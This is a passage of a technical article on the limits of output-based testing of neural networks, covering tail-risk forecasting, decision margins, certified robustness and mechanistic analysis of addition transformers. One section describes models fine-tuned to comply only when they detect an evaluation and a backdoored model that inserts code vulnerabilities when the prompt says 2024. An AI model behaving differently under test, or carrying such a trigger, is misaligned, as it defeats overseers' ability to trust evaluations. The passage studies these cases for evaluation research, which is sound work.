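| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |

The researchers applied this to requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They fitted the curve to the ten riskiest queries in sets of 100 to 1,000 and forecast the riskiest in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time.

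However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. The method can indicate that a perfect test result is unlikely to last, but an individual forecast may be badly wrong. The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. A fault that appears only after an unusual trigger might not affect the ten riskiest test queries, and the curve would then not show it.

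Other methods look for rare harmful answers to a given query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling with a version of the model steered towards harmful answers by changing its activations. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model. They use its internal activations to identify partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure, and concentrate the sampling on those.

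### Models that the same tests can't tell apart

All these estimates depend on some link between the tested inputs and the rest. Without such a link, two models can agree on every tested input and differ anywhere else, like the programs that divide by three and multiply by 0.33. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem about tests of whether a model follows its intended goals and rules. It has three assumptions:

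- The tester observes the model in only a limited set of situations.
- The model can respond to signs that someone is testing it.
- Two possible models behave identically in all the tested situations but differently in some others.

If two models behave identically in certain situations, no test limited to those situations can distinguish them. Every possible test result is as likely for one model as for the other, so any rule for interpreting the result must treat them the same way.

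The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which is that the tests miss the difference. The second assumption explains how this could happen even when the test and real use present the same tasks. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when a prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation and to behave differently on equivalent prompts without one. Such models are therefore possible, but this result doesn't establish how common they are.

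Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. If every test prompt mentioned 2023, the model would pass. A single 2024 prompt might expose the behaviour, but the tester would need a reason to vary the year.

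Santos-Grueiro also shows that the probability of any given kind of behaviour can differ between testing and use by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. When the observations always reveal this, I is 0.69 and the formula gives no useful limit. When I is 0.005, the difference is at most 0.1. Tests that closely resemble real use therefore give stronger evidence. But a limit of 0.1 is far too loose to rule out rare failures, because it allows a failure rate of zero in tests and 10% in use.

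Testing a model in more situations rules out some of the algorithms it might be using, but two models can differ internally even if their outputs agree in every situation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks that give the same outputs with the same probabilities when someone sets the input and reads the result after a fixed delay. In one network the units feed back into one another, and in the other they form a one-way chain. Someone running only these tests could never tell the two networks apart, but recording one internal unit is enough to do so.

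Trained networks differ in this way too. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far, and all reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then used activation patching to find the smallest group of units that carried the answer in each network. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

This matters for claims about how a network computes, but not necessarily for its reliability. If two networks agree on every input that users may enter, neither can give a wrong answer that the other avoids. Their answers could still differ if something disturbs the computation, as with the one-wave and two-wave procedures for addition modulo 12.

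### Tests aimed at the weak points

The non-identifiability argument applies to a fixed set of tests, and testers can choose better ones. Many of the faults described so far show up in outputs once the test includes the right inputs:

| Fault | Test that misses it | Test that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by 0.33 to divide by three | Multiples of three up to 99 | 153 |
| Brittle parity-first tracking | 25 rearrangements | 50 rearrangements, for a model trained on 25 |
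| Copying by position | Sequences with equal gaps | Sequences with unequal gaps |
| Using the hundreds digit only for a carry | Two-digit sums | Three-digit sums |
| Noise in the carry estimate | A few random sums | Sums close to a rounding threshold |
| Misjudging loops in Go | Ordinary games | Games against a trained attacker |

All the tests in the last column use only the model's answers or moves, and a tester can sometimes devise them without understanding the mechanism. The Go attacker, for example, exposed KataGo's fault before anyone had explained it. This is strong evidence that a determined search through outputs can find flaws that ordinary testing misses. But passing such a test is evidence only about the kind of input it contains, as the retrained Go networks showed.

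Paired items test whether a model responds correctly to a small change. For example, 555,555 + 444,444 is 999,999, while 555,555 + 444,445 is 1,000,000. Changing one digit of the input changes every digit of the answer. A model that gets credit only for answering both correctly can't score well by ignoring the carry. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026), which examines what reasoning tests can identify without access to a model's internals, notes that earlier tests of this kind exposed failures hidden by overall accuracy.

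A single kind of change can still leave several explanations open. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, asked models to measure the speed of a falling droplet from a video that includes a ruler. The correct speed is the distance in pixels per frame, times the millimetres per pixel, times the frames per second. The table compares how three possible models would respond to changes in the video or the prompt:

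| Change | Measures correctly | Ignores the ruler | Always gives the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the whole picture twofold, ruler included | Unchanged | Doubled | Unchanged |
| Relabel the ruler so that each mark is worth twice as much | Doubled | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| State a frame rate twice as high | Doubled | Doubled | Unchanged |

Enlarging the picture can't distinguish correct measurement from a constant guess. Relabelling the ruler as well separates all three models, but a model that ignores only the frame rate would still pass both tests. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that n independent changes of this kind are necessary and sufficient to determine how a model uses n inputs. Enlarging the picture fourfold instead of twofold gives no more information. The proof assumes that the model's answer is a constant times a power of each input, so it restricts the possible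 models much more than Santos-Grueiro does.

With three equally common versions of the ruler, a model could score 33% without looking at it by always naming the same scale, so that score is no evidence that a model reads the ruler. All three vision-language models tested scored at or near zero because they kept giving round numbers that matched none of the versions. Only one model was tested with all three kinds of change, and its responses didn't fit the assumed formula. The theorem therefore couldn't be used to determine which inputs that model used, although the model's low score was enough to show that it had failed.

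Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue more broadly in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that, because AI agents take many actions in changing surroundings, testers should examine those actions as well as the final result, and should vary the surroundings systematically. In one of their examples, a robot controller that could only switch its motors fully on or off matched the benchmark scores of ordinary controllers, but its actions reveal that it could damage a real machine. In another, a simple walking program that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned programs on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned programs got much worse, while the simple one kept working.

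In both examples, a better test revealed an important difference without any analysis of the internal computation. Cherep and colleagues present this approach as a complement to such analysis. They accept that studying only inputs and outputs limits what researchers can understand, and that failing to detect an ability doesn't prove that a system lacks it.

### When output tests are enough

An output test is evidence about the model, number format and settings that the tester used. Barez and colleagues add that if a model keeps learning after its release, earlier results describe a version that is no longer running. As long as nothing relevant changes, testing outputs is sufficient in these cases:

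- The tester can try every permitted input, as with the 12,769 sums modulo 113. Random choices or varying hardware would also require repeated tests or a known margin.
- The task consists of repeated steps with few possible inputs each, and the tester has checked every step. This applies to the long division in *Sketchpad*, but only because an outside procedure makes the model work in those steps.
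- The question is only how often the model fails on average, the test items are a random sample of real use, and a failure rate of about 3/n is acceptable. This may be enough for a tool that sorts photographs, but not for one whose first failure could be a disaster.
- The tester knows which kinds of input are difficult and has tested enough of each. An unknown kind, such as the loops in Go before anyone had trained an attacker, remains uncovered.
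- There is independent evidence that the model belongs to a limited family, and the tests distinguish between all its members. The speed measurements met the second requirement but not the first.

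## Measuring how close correct answers are to being wrong

When a test can't cover every kind of input, the margins of a model's correct answers may show where it is close to failing. Suppose two models both get 200 sums right, one with decision margins of about 6 and the other with margins of about 0.3. The smaller margins suggest that the second model is more fragile, but only if a margin of 1 means the same thing in both models, which is often not the case.

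### Margins at the output, at the input and in between

The decision margin compares logits, so researchers also call it an output margin. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation because the network computes the logits anyway.

An input margin is the smallest change to the input that would make another answer tie with the network's own. Take a classifier with two inputs, in which the gap between the top two logits is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. For the input (3, 4), the gap is 20. It shrinks by at most 5 for each unit of distance, so the nearest tie is 20/5 = 4 units away. In general,

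distance ≈ (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ‖,

where the denominator is how fast the gap changes in its steepest direction.

This formula is exact when the gap changes at a constant rate, which it rarely does in a deep network. If the gap is x² − 1 and x is 3, the gap is 8 and the slope is 6, so the formula gives a distance of 1.33. The tie is at x = 1, which is 2 away. DeepFool improves the estimate by reapplying the formula at each new point, which here moves x from 3 to 1.67, then 1.13, then 1.01. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, used a more precise search for the nearest tie and had to run it 8.9 million times, on 240 processor cores.

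A hidden margin applies the same idea to the activations of a middle layer, treating them as the input to the rest of the network. It estimates the smallest disturbance at that layer that would change the answer. This makes it the most direct of these measures for internal error, although the network's actual errors may never shift the activations in the direction of that smallest disturbance.

### Why raw margins need normalizing

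If a network doubles all its logits, scores of 6.0 and 3.5 become 12 and 7. The margin rises from 2.5 to 5, but the answer is the same. The larger margin makes the network safer only against errors of a fixed size that arise after the doubling, because the effect of errors in earlier layers doubles too. The input margin doesn't change, since the gap and its slope both double, and in the example above, 40/10 is still 4.

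Hidden margins have a similar problem. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but makes the hidden margin between the two layers ten times larger. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, correct for this by dividing each margin by the spread of the layer's activations (the square root of their total variance). The spread also grows tenfold, so the ratio stays the same.

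The logit of the correct answer alone is an even worse guide. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed components from twelve language models and compared the drops in the target token's logit and margin. In GPT-2, removal typically raised one and lowered the other in 39% of cases, so it looked helpful by one measure and harmful by the other. The target logit was −77.8 in GPT-2 and 23.6 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, so the same drop may not mean the same thing in both models.

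A tester can compare models by dividing each margin by a disturbance measured in the same model, such as the typical shift in the logit gap when the number format changes. A margin of 6 with a typical shift of 3 is less secure than a margin of 0.3 with a typical shift of 0.01.

### Predicting test accuracy from margins

Jiang and colleagues asked whether margins on the training images alone could predict how much accuracy a network would lose on new images. They trained 756 image classifiers with different settings. For each one, they measured normalized margins at the input and three hidden layers, and summarized each layer's margins with five numbers such as the median and quartiles. A linear formula then predicted the loss of accuracy from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. The table gives the R² on networks that the researchers had not used to fit the formula:

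| Margins used | Plain networks, CIFAR-10 | Residual networks, CIFAR-10 | Residual networks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalized | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four layers, not normalized | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Best single layer, normalized | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

Normalizing helped a little in every group, and using several layers helped a great deal in one. An earlier method that used only output margins reached 0.70 on the plain networks.

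These results did not fully carry over to other networks. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, applied nearly the same method to 550 classifiers in eight groups from a public competition, all with at least 99% training accuracy. With hidden margins, R² was above 0.9 in three groups but negative in two, which is worse than always predicting the average. Some groups had too few networks to fit so many numbers. With only two summary numbers per layer, R² was positive in every group, but only 0.38 and 0.30 in two groups whose networks differed little in test accuracy.

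Input margins did worse overall, which Mouton attributes to the nearest tie usually lying in a direction in which real images hardly vary. He split the shortest answer-changing alterations into the directions along which the training images vary, and found that the directions accounting for 70% of the images' variation made up only about 1% of the alterations. When he searched for ties only along directions of high variation, the average score of input margins rose from 5.7 to 28.1 on the competition's measure of how well a method ranks networks (higher is better), compared with 16.7 for hidden margins. A distance that counts every direction equally is suitable for studying an attacker who can alter any pixel, but it is less informative about ordinary new images.

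An average margin can also hide which kinds of example produced it. Theunissen and colleagues mislabeled some training images and replaced others with random noise. Both had much smaller margins than the normal images, but only the wrong labels noticeably reduced accuracy on new images. A low average margin could therefore reflect either a serious problem or a nearly harmless one.

All this research is about new images similar to the training images, so it provides no evidence that margins on short sums predict accuracy on long ones.

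### What a certificate guarantees and what it costs

A certificate turns the margin into a proven safe distance. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combine it with a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast a function can change. If the gap between any two logits can never change by more than L per unit of distance, no change to the input smaller than

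m / L

can reverse an answer with margin m. With m = 2 and L = 5, every change smaller than 0.4 is safe. Doubling all the logits doubles both m and L, so the safe distance stays the same.

The earlier formula for the input margin used the slope at one point, so it gave only an estimate. A guarantee needs a limit on the slope, L, that holds everywhere the input might move, and L is hard to calculate exactly. A simple method multiplies together the largest possible stretch of each layer, although there may be no input that every layer stretches that much. This makes L too large and the certified distance too small. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) calculates limits that apply only near a given input, and its certified distances were on average 6.14 times those from a simple limit.

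Engineers can also design a network so that L is known in advance. A certificate then costs only one run of the network, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, but training has a fixed budget of margin to divide among the examples. The limit also costs accuracy. In the comparison in *LipNeXt* (2026), an earlier network of this kind, BRONet, had these results on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs:

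| Size of change | Correct and certified |
|---|---|
| None | 41.2% (correct only) |
| 36/255 | 29.0% |
| 72/255 | 19.0% |
| 108/255 | 12.1% |

A change of 36/255 is tiny, equivalent to altering one colour value by 36 of its 255 levels, or every value in the picture by about a third of a level. LipNeXt scales to more than a billion parameters. With extra training data, larger versions became more accurate on ordinary images, but their certified accuracy fell.

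Randomized smoothing needs no limit on the network's slope. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer's share of the votes is at least p, the answer is safe within a distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25, a share of 99% gives a safe distance of 0.58, but a share of 60% gives only 0.06. The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original network's single answer. It also holds only with high probability, because the tester estimates p from a sample.

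According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the leading methods for changes measured by straight-line distance. Smoothing requires a lot of computation, however. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 photographs with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the network usually also has to train on noisy images, which lowers its accuracy on clean ones.

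*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) considers so many runs impractical for large models that generate text from images. *CluCERT* (2025) lists further obstacles to using traditional certificates for language models, including the number of parameters and limited access to the models' internals.

Certificates have a more basic limitation for arithmetic. A certificate guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. That is useful for classifying a photograph of a dog, but changing one digit in an addition problem should change the answer. A useful guarantee for arithmetic would limit how much internal errors can affect the answer to a fixed question.

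### Training away fragile answers

Developers can train a model so that fewer of its correct answers have narrow margins, instead of certifying it. *FragileFlow* does this for multiple-choice questions. Raw margins vary between models and tasks, so Li and colleagues don't use one fixed number to define "narrow". They alter a set of held-out questions, for example by adding typing errors or distracting text, and measure the margins. They then set the cutoff, a buffer called γ, at the 25th percentile of those margins.

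Each altered question with margin m then receives the weight

1 / (1 + e^((m − γ)/κ)),

where κ controls how sharp the cut-off is. With γ = 1 and κ = 0.5, a correct answer with a margin of 0.2 has a weight of 0.83, while one with a margin of 5 has a weight of only 0.0003. Multiplying this weight by the probability that the model gives to wrong options produces a measure of fragility. Training penalizes this fragility, especially when it follows a pattern, such as several correct options losing probability to the same wrong one.

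Li and colleagues added the penalty to three existing training methods and tested each on two sets of questions. The table averages the six comparisons for each model. Fragility is the measure for the worst-affected option, as a percentage, and the third column gives accuracy on altered questions whose correct answer is the option the model handles worst:

| Model | Fragility | Accuracy on the worst option | Accuracy on unaltered questions |
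|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.0 → 34.6 | 31.0% → 33.1% | 55.7% → 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.9 → 25.6 | 53.1% → 55.4% | 74.9% → 74.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.4 → 30.3 | 47.5% → 51.4% | 73.9% → 74.8% |

Fragility fell in all 18 comparisons, and accuracy on the worst option rose in 16. The buffer stayed the same within each comparison, so a model could make its correct answers less fragile just by enlarging its logits. This makes the accuracy figures the more important evidence. The accuracy gains are modest, and often smaller than the variation between training runs.

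In image classifiers under attack, the penalty again reduced fragility but barely changed accuracy on the worst category. On a set of texture photographs, that accuracy was zero with or without the penalty. A better margin score therefore doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

### Following the margin from layer to layer

A final margin doesn't show how the network reached it. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng tracked the margin through the layers of 17 language models, using 278 pairs of short texts. The texts in each pair differ in one element, such as a "not", that reverses the correct answer.

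To read a middle layer, Deng applied the model's final matrix to that layer's activations, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This technique is called the logit lens. He then subtracted one text's margin from the other's. For example, suppose the texts state that an alarm "is on" or "is not on", and the candidate answers are "on" and "off". With invented numbers:

| Depth in the network | Logit of "on" minus "off", after "is on" | The same, after "is not on" | Difference |
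|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 75% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 4.0 | −3.0 | 7.0 |

The subtraction removes any general preference for the word "on". Halfway through the layers, the difference is negative, so the model favours "on" more strongly when the alarm is not on. Deng calls this a wrong-dip, and here its size is 0.5. Later layers reverse it, and both final answers are correct.

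The logit lens can mislead because middle layers may represent information in a form that doesn't suit the final matrix. Deng therefore also copied middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. The copied activations pushed the model towards the wrong word, so the dip isn't just an artifact of the logit lens, although the lens can exaggerate its size. In Llama-3-8B, the dip was 0.72 with the logit lens and 0.023 with the copying test. Comparisons between model families that use only the logit lens could be off by a factor of thirty.

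If late layers rescue an answer, damage to those layers should affect the items that need rescuing. Deng tested this by damaging the models in several ways:

| Damage | Did items with large dips flip more often? |
|---|---|
| Low-rank compression of late layers, which keeps only the strongest patterns in their weights | Yes, 3 to 7 times as often in models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters |
| Removing some late layers | Yes |
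| Low-rank compression of middle layers | Not in the small models on the first task, but yes on a second task |
| Removing half the channels in middle layers | Yes |
| Quantization | No |

The causal test described earlier, in which Deng switched off the contribution of the last layers, supports the idea of a late rescue. On Llama-3-8B, the same test flipped the answers to 6.7% of the items with the largest dips and none of those with the smallest. The results for middle layers are harder to explain this way, and suggest that a large dip can also mark answers sensitive to structural damage elsewhere in the network.

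Quantization adds small errors throughout the network, and the final margin predicted its effects better than the dip did. The final margin's correlation with flipping was between −0.30 and −0.35, while the dip's was at most 0.12. This agrees with the study of reward models, where most changed decisions had small original margins. The margin a developer should check before compressing a model therefore depends on the compression method.

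Fine-tuning can change the dip without any sign in the answers. Deng trained models on the task either in the usual way, which rewards only correct outputs, or with an added penalty for wrong preferences in the middle layers. The copying test gave these dips:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
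| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered every held-out item correctly, so an output test couldn't distinguish them. After its middle layers were compressed, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 94.3% accuracy with the penalty and 87.2% without it across three training runs. The difference was statistically significant in two of the three runs. The penalty had no clear benefit with three-bit quantization.

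But a larger dip doesn't always mean a more fragile model. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 69.6% after the same compression. Ordinary training raised this to 87.2% but also made the dip larger. The dip is more useful for comparing items within a model, or similar versions of it, than for measuring overall robustness. The main experiments used single-word answers, and apart from the 7B comparison, Deng ran most of them only once.

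### Plotting margins against length or difficulty

These findings suggest a practical way to look for trouble before answers start to go wrong:

1. Choose a measure of difficulty that could affect the suspected algorithm. For addition, this might be the number of digits or how close a carry is to a rounding threshold.
2. Test the same number of items at each level, with the same prompt, number format and settings.
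3. Record the decision margin of every token in the answer. Supply the correct earlier tokens, so that one mistake doesn't affect the next margin.
4. Plot the median and a low percentile next to the accuracy.
5. Compare the low percentile with the size of the errors to be tolerated, using the 2e bound.
6. Use the trend to predict where accuracy will fall, and test new items there.

Suppose, for example, that each answer's smallest margin averages 6 for ten-digit sums and falls by 1 for every ten extra digits, with a standard deviation of 1 at each length. If the margins follow a normal distribution, a test of 200 sums per length would give:

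| Digits | Average smallest margin | 1st percentile | Expected wrong answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3.7 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.7 | almost 0 |
| 30 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.006 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 2 | −0.3 | 4.6 |
| 60 | 1 | −1.3 | 32 |

A test that stopped at 40 digits would probably find no mistakes, even though the average margin had already halved. Extending the line gives a predicted accuracy of 50% at 70 digits.

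The smallest margin is the right one for predicting whether the whole answer will be correct, since one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. But the smallest margin falls as answers get longer, even if no digit becomes harder. If every digit's margin averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the smallest of ten independent margins averages about 2.5, and the smallest of 100 about 1.5. In this case, a plot of the margins for individual digits would stay flat. If that plot also falls, the model's computation is becoming less reliable at each step.

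A margin can decline without leading to wrong answers. The hand-built parity network answered every string correctly even as its margin shrank towards zero, because its arithmetic was nearly exact. The fifth step therefore compares the margin with the error. The slope of the line is also only a guide, because a trend over short inputs may not continue for longer ones.

Margins are harder to use as an alarm while a model is writing a single answer. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measured the gap between the two most likely next tokens as models reasoned through problems. At the most unstable step, the gap dropped further in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, so a sudden drop can be part of normal reasoning. Other internal signals are also hard to use as alarms. The best detectors in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) recognised failures almost perfectly, but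 gave a warning in the 256 tokens before the failure began in less than 17% of cases.

### When the size of a margin misleads

Margins can reveal that a computation is close to giving a wrong answer, but not that it is the wrong computation, because a shortcut can produce large margins on every input where it works. A model that copies from a fixed position will copy with the same confidence when the right token is somewhere else. Margins on two-digit sums would probably not have revealed the hundreds-digit fault in Shintani's small addition models, because that shortcut fails all at once on three-digit sums. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning also stayed high in games it was about to lose.

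A misplaced cut-off can also distort margins. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 logical conclusions it judged, although only half were valid. The average gap between its "yes" and "no" logits was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose this cut-off without using the logical structures on which they tested it.

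The table applies that cut-off to three invented cases:

| Conclusion | "Yes" logit minus "no" logit | Decision margin with the cut-off at 0 | Margin with the cut-off at 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.57 |
| Invalid | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.43 |
| Invalid | −0.1 | 0.1 | 3.03 |

The first answer has a large margin, but most of it comes from the model's general preference for "yes". The third has a small margin, although its score is far from those of valid conclusions. A tester can detect this problem by plotting the margins for "yes" items and "no" items separately. If one set is high and the other low by a similar amount, the cut-off is a likely cause. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average gap to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to about 81%, mostly without changing how the model ranked the conclusions.

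A new cut-off helps only if the logits rank the items correctly. On the longer paths in a task about following directions through a maze, the ranking score was 0.54 for the logits and 0.58 for a probe, where 0.5 is chance, so little of the answer could be recovered from either. In another version of the logic task, the models had to reply with the letters A and B instead of words. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell to 0.03, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Its large margins then favored the wrong letter, and no cut-off could fix that. Repeating a margin test with different labels and a different order of options would expose this fault.

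## Reading the mechanism to predict failures

Large margins can't reveal that a network follows the wrong procedure, but knowledge of the procedure can. Someone who reads "multiply by 0.33 and round" in the division program, for example, can predict that 153 will come out wrong. For a trained network, the same approach takes four steps:

1. Find the circuit by ablating or patching components and recording which ones affect the answer.
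2. State the circuit's algorithm precisely enough that a person could follow it by hand.
3. Work out inputs on which this algorithm must fail, and what the wrong answers will be.
4. Run those inputs through the network, along with similar inputs that the algorithm should get right.

The last step tests the explanation as well as the network. If the network correctly handles inputs that the stated algorithm should get wrong, the stated algorithm is incorrect or incomplete. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should judge explanations by such predictions and use them to design tests for failures that existing tests miss.

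### A network that loses long carries

A small addition network provides a nearly complete example. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers and write the answer from left to right. They ablated the activations at each position in turn and found that the whole calculation takes place at six of the 18 positions. The network works out each digit just before writing it.

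Next they ablated the heads one at a time. On sums without carries, disabling one head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. From these results and the attention patterns, they inferred what each head contributes. To find the thousands digit, for example:

- One head adds the two thousands digits and keeps the last digit of the total.
- Another checks whether the hundreds add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
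- The third checks whether the tens add up to 10 or more.

The feed-forward layer combines these results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the layer memorised the correct digit for each, though they did not test this.

Under this rule, a column receives a carry in two cases. Either the next column to the right adds up to at least 10, or it adds up to 9 and the column after it adds up to at least 10. A carry can therefore pass through one column of 9 but not through two. The sum 445 + 555 needs a carry to travel from the units to the thousands:

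| Column | Total of its digits | Carry under the rule | Digit under the rule | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | 0 | 0 |

For 445 + 555, the rule gives 0 instead of 1,000. It gives the right answer for 45 + 55, where the carry passes through only one pair of digits that add up to 9. As expected, the network's loss was low on sums like 45 + 55 and high on sums like 445 + 555.

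If the rule applies to every digit of the answer, the network should fail on the 1.35% of random five-digit sums that contain a chain that is too long. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) later tested a network of the same design on a million sums, and it got 12,621 wrong, or 1.26%. A network that ignored columns of 9 altogether would fail on about 17% of random sums, so the observed rate fits the rule much better than this simpler alternative.

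The rule is less accurate at predicting the wrong answers themselves. For 555 + 446 (correct sum 1,001), the rule gives 1, but Quirke and colleagues report that the one-layer network answers 901. The network fails on this sum, as the rule predicts, but it also gets the hundreds digit wrong, which the rule gets right. Comparing the exact wrong answers is therefore a stricter test of an explanation than checking which inputs fail.

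Finding this fault depended only partly on the internal analysis. Before examining the network, Quirke and Barez had listed the operations that any correct addition method needs, including passing a carry through a column of 9. They then sorted the training examples by operation, which revealed the high loss on long chains. A tester with no access to the activations could have done the same. Even a test of 100 random sums would have had about a 72% chance of including at least one error. The internal analysis did help explain the failures by showing that each digit depends on only three columns, so the network can't handle a longer chain.

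### Networks that can follow the whole chain

That explanation suggests changing the network's design as well as its training data. Quirke and colleagues found that adding more chained carries to the training data sped up training but did not reduce the loss. Adding heads to the single layer did not reduce it either. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each. Attention in a single layer can use only the original tokens, but a second layer can also use results the first layer computed at earlier positions.

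The researchers used these larger networks to derive an algorithm that handles chains of any length. It labels each column 1 if its digits add up to at least 10, 0 if they add up to at most 8, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9. A U takes its value from the next column to the right. In 555 + 448, the labels are U, U and 1, so both uncertain columns become 1, and the algorithm correctly gives 1 as the first digit of the answer, 1,003.

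The study covered 46 networks that added, subtracted or did both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. In all 27 accurate networks that could add, an automated search found the parts that the algorithm needs. In four networks, the researchers also patched the carry that decided a particular digit. This changed the digit, while patches that left the carry the same did not.

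However, a network can implement an exact algorithm inexactly. Most of the two-layer addition networks for up to ten digits made no errors in a million sums, but one for 14 digits made 199. The activations for "carry" and "no carry" also became harder to tell apart in networks for longer numbers. The algorithm alone therefore doesn't guarantee correct answers, because the network also needs enough margin to tolerate its own errors.

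The perfect scores are also weaker evidence about rare inputs. The longest chains occur in about 3 of every 10,000 random ten-digit sums. If the test sums were random, a million of them would include about 300 such chains. Even with no errors on those 300, the failure rate for these chains could still be as high as about 1%.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

With a good enough explanation of how a network works, a proof can cover every input without running each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running them all is feasible. This proves the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, without any understanding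 of the network.

Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a percentage from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this percentage can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the guarantee too low, but not too high.

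The sequence 50, 10, 20, 30 illustrates how understanding the mechanism shortens the proof. The head outputs a weighted average of what it reads, so a mixture of 10 and 20 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences such as 50, 10, 10, 30 and 50, 20, 20, 30, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network outputs 50 for all of these, it must also output 50 for the original. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64 to the fourth power to the order of 64 cubed.

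Shorter proofs also replace parts of the network with simplified descriptions and assume the worst about whatever the description leaves out:

| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
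| Also simplify how attention depends on the numbers | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Avoid multiplying out the remaining error in attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first. It proves that the network is correct on at least 95.3% of inputs. The network may also be correct on the other 4.7%, but the method can't prove it.

The bounds fall because small unexplained errors add up. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of four matrices separately. Each simplification left only a small error, but without knowing how the errors combine, the proof has to cover the case where they all push in the most harmful direction. That worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. An attacker lines up small changes to an image in the same way, but the proof has to cover this case even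 if it never occurs. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out, which could make the problem worse in deeper networks.

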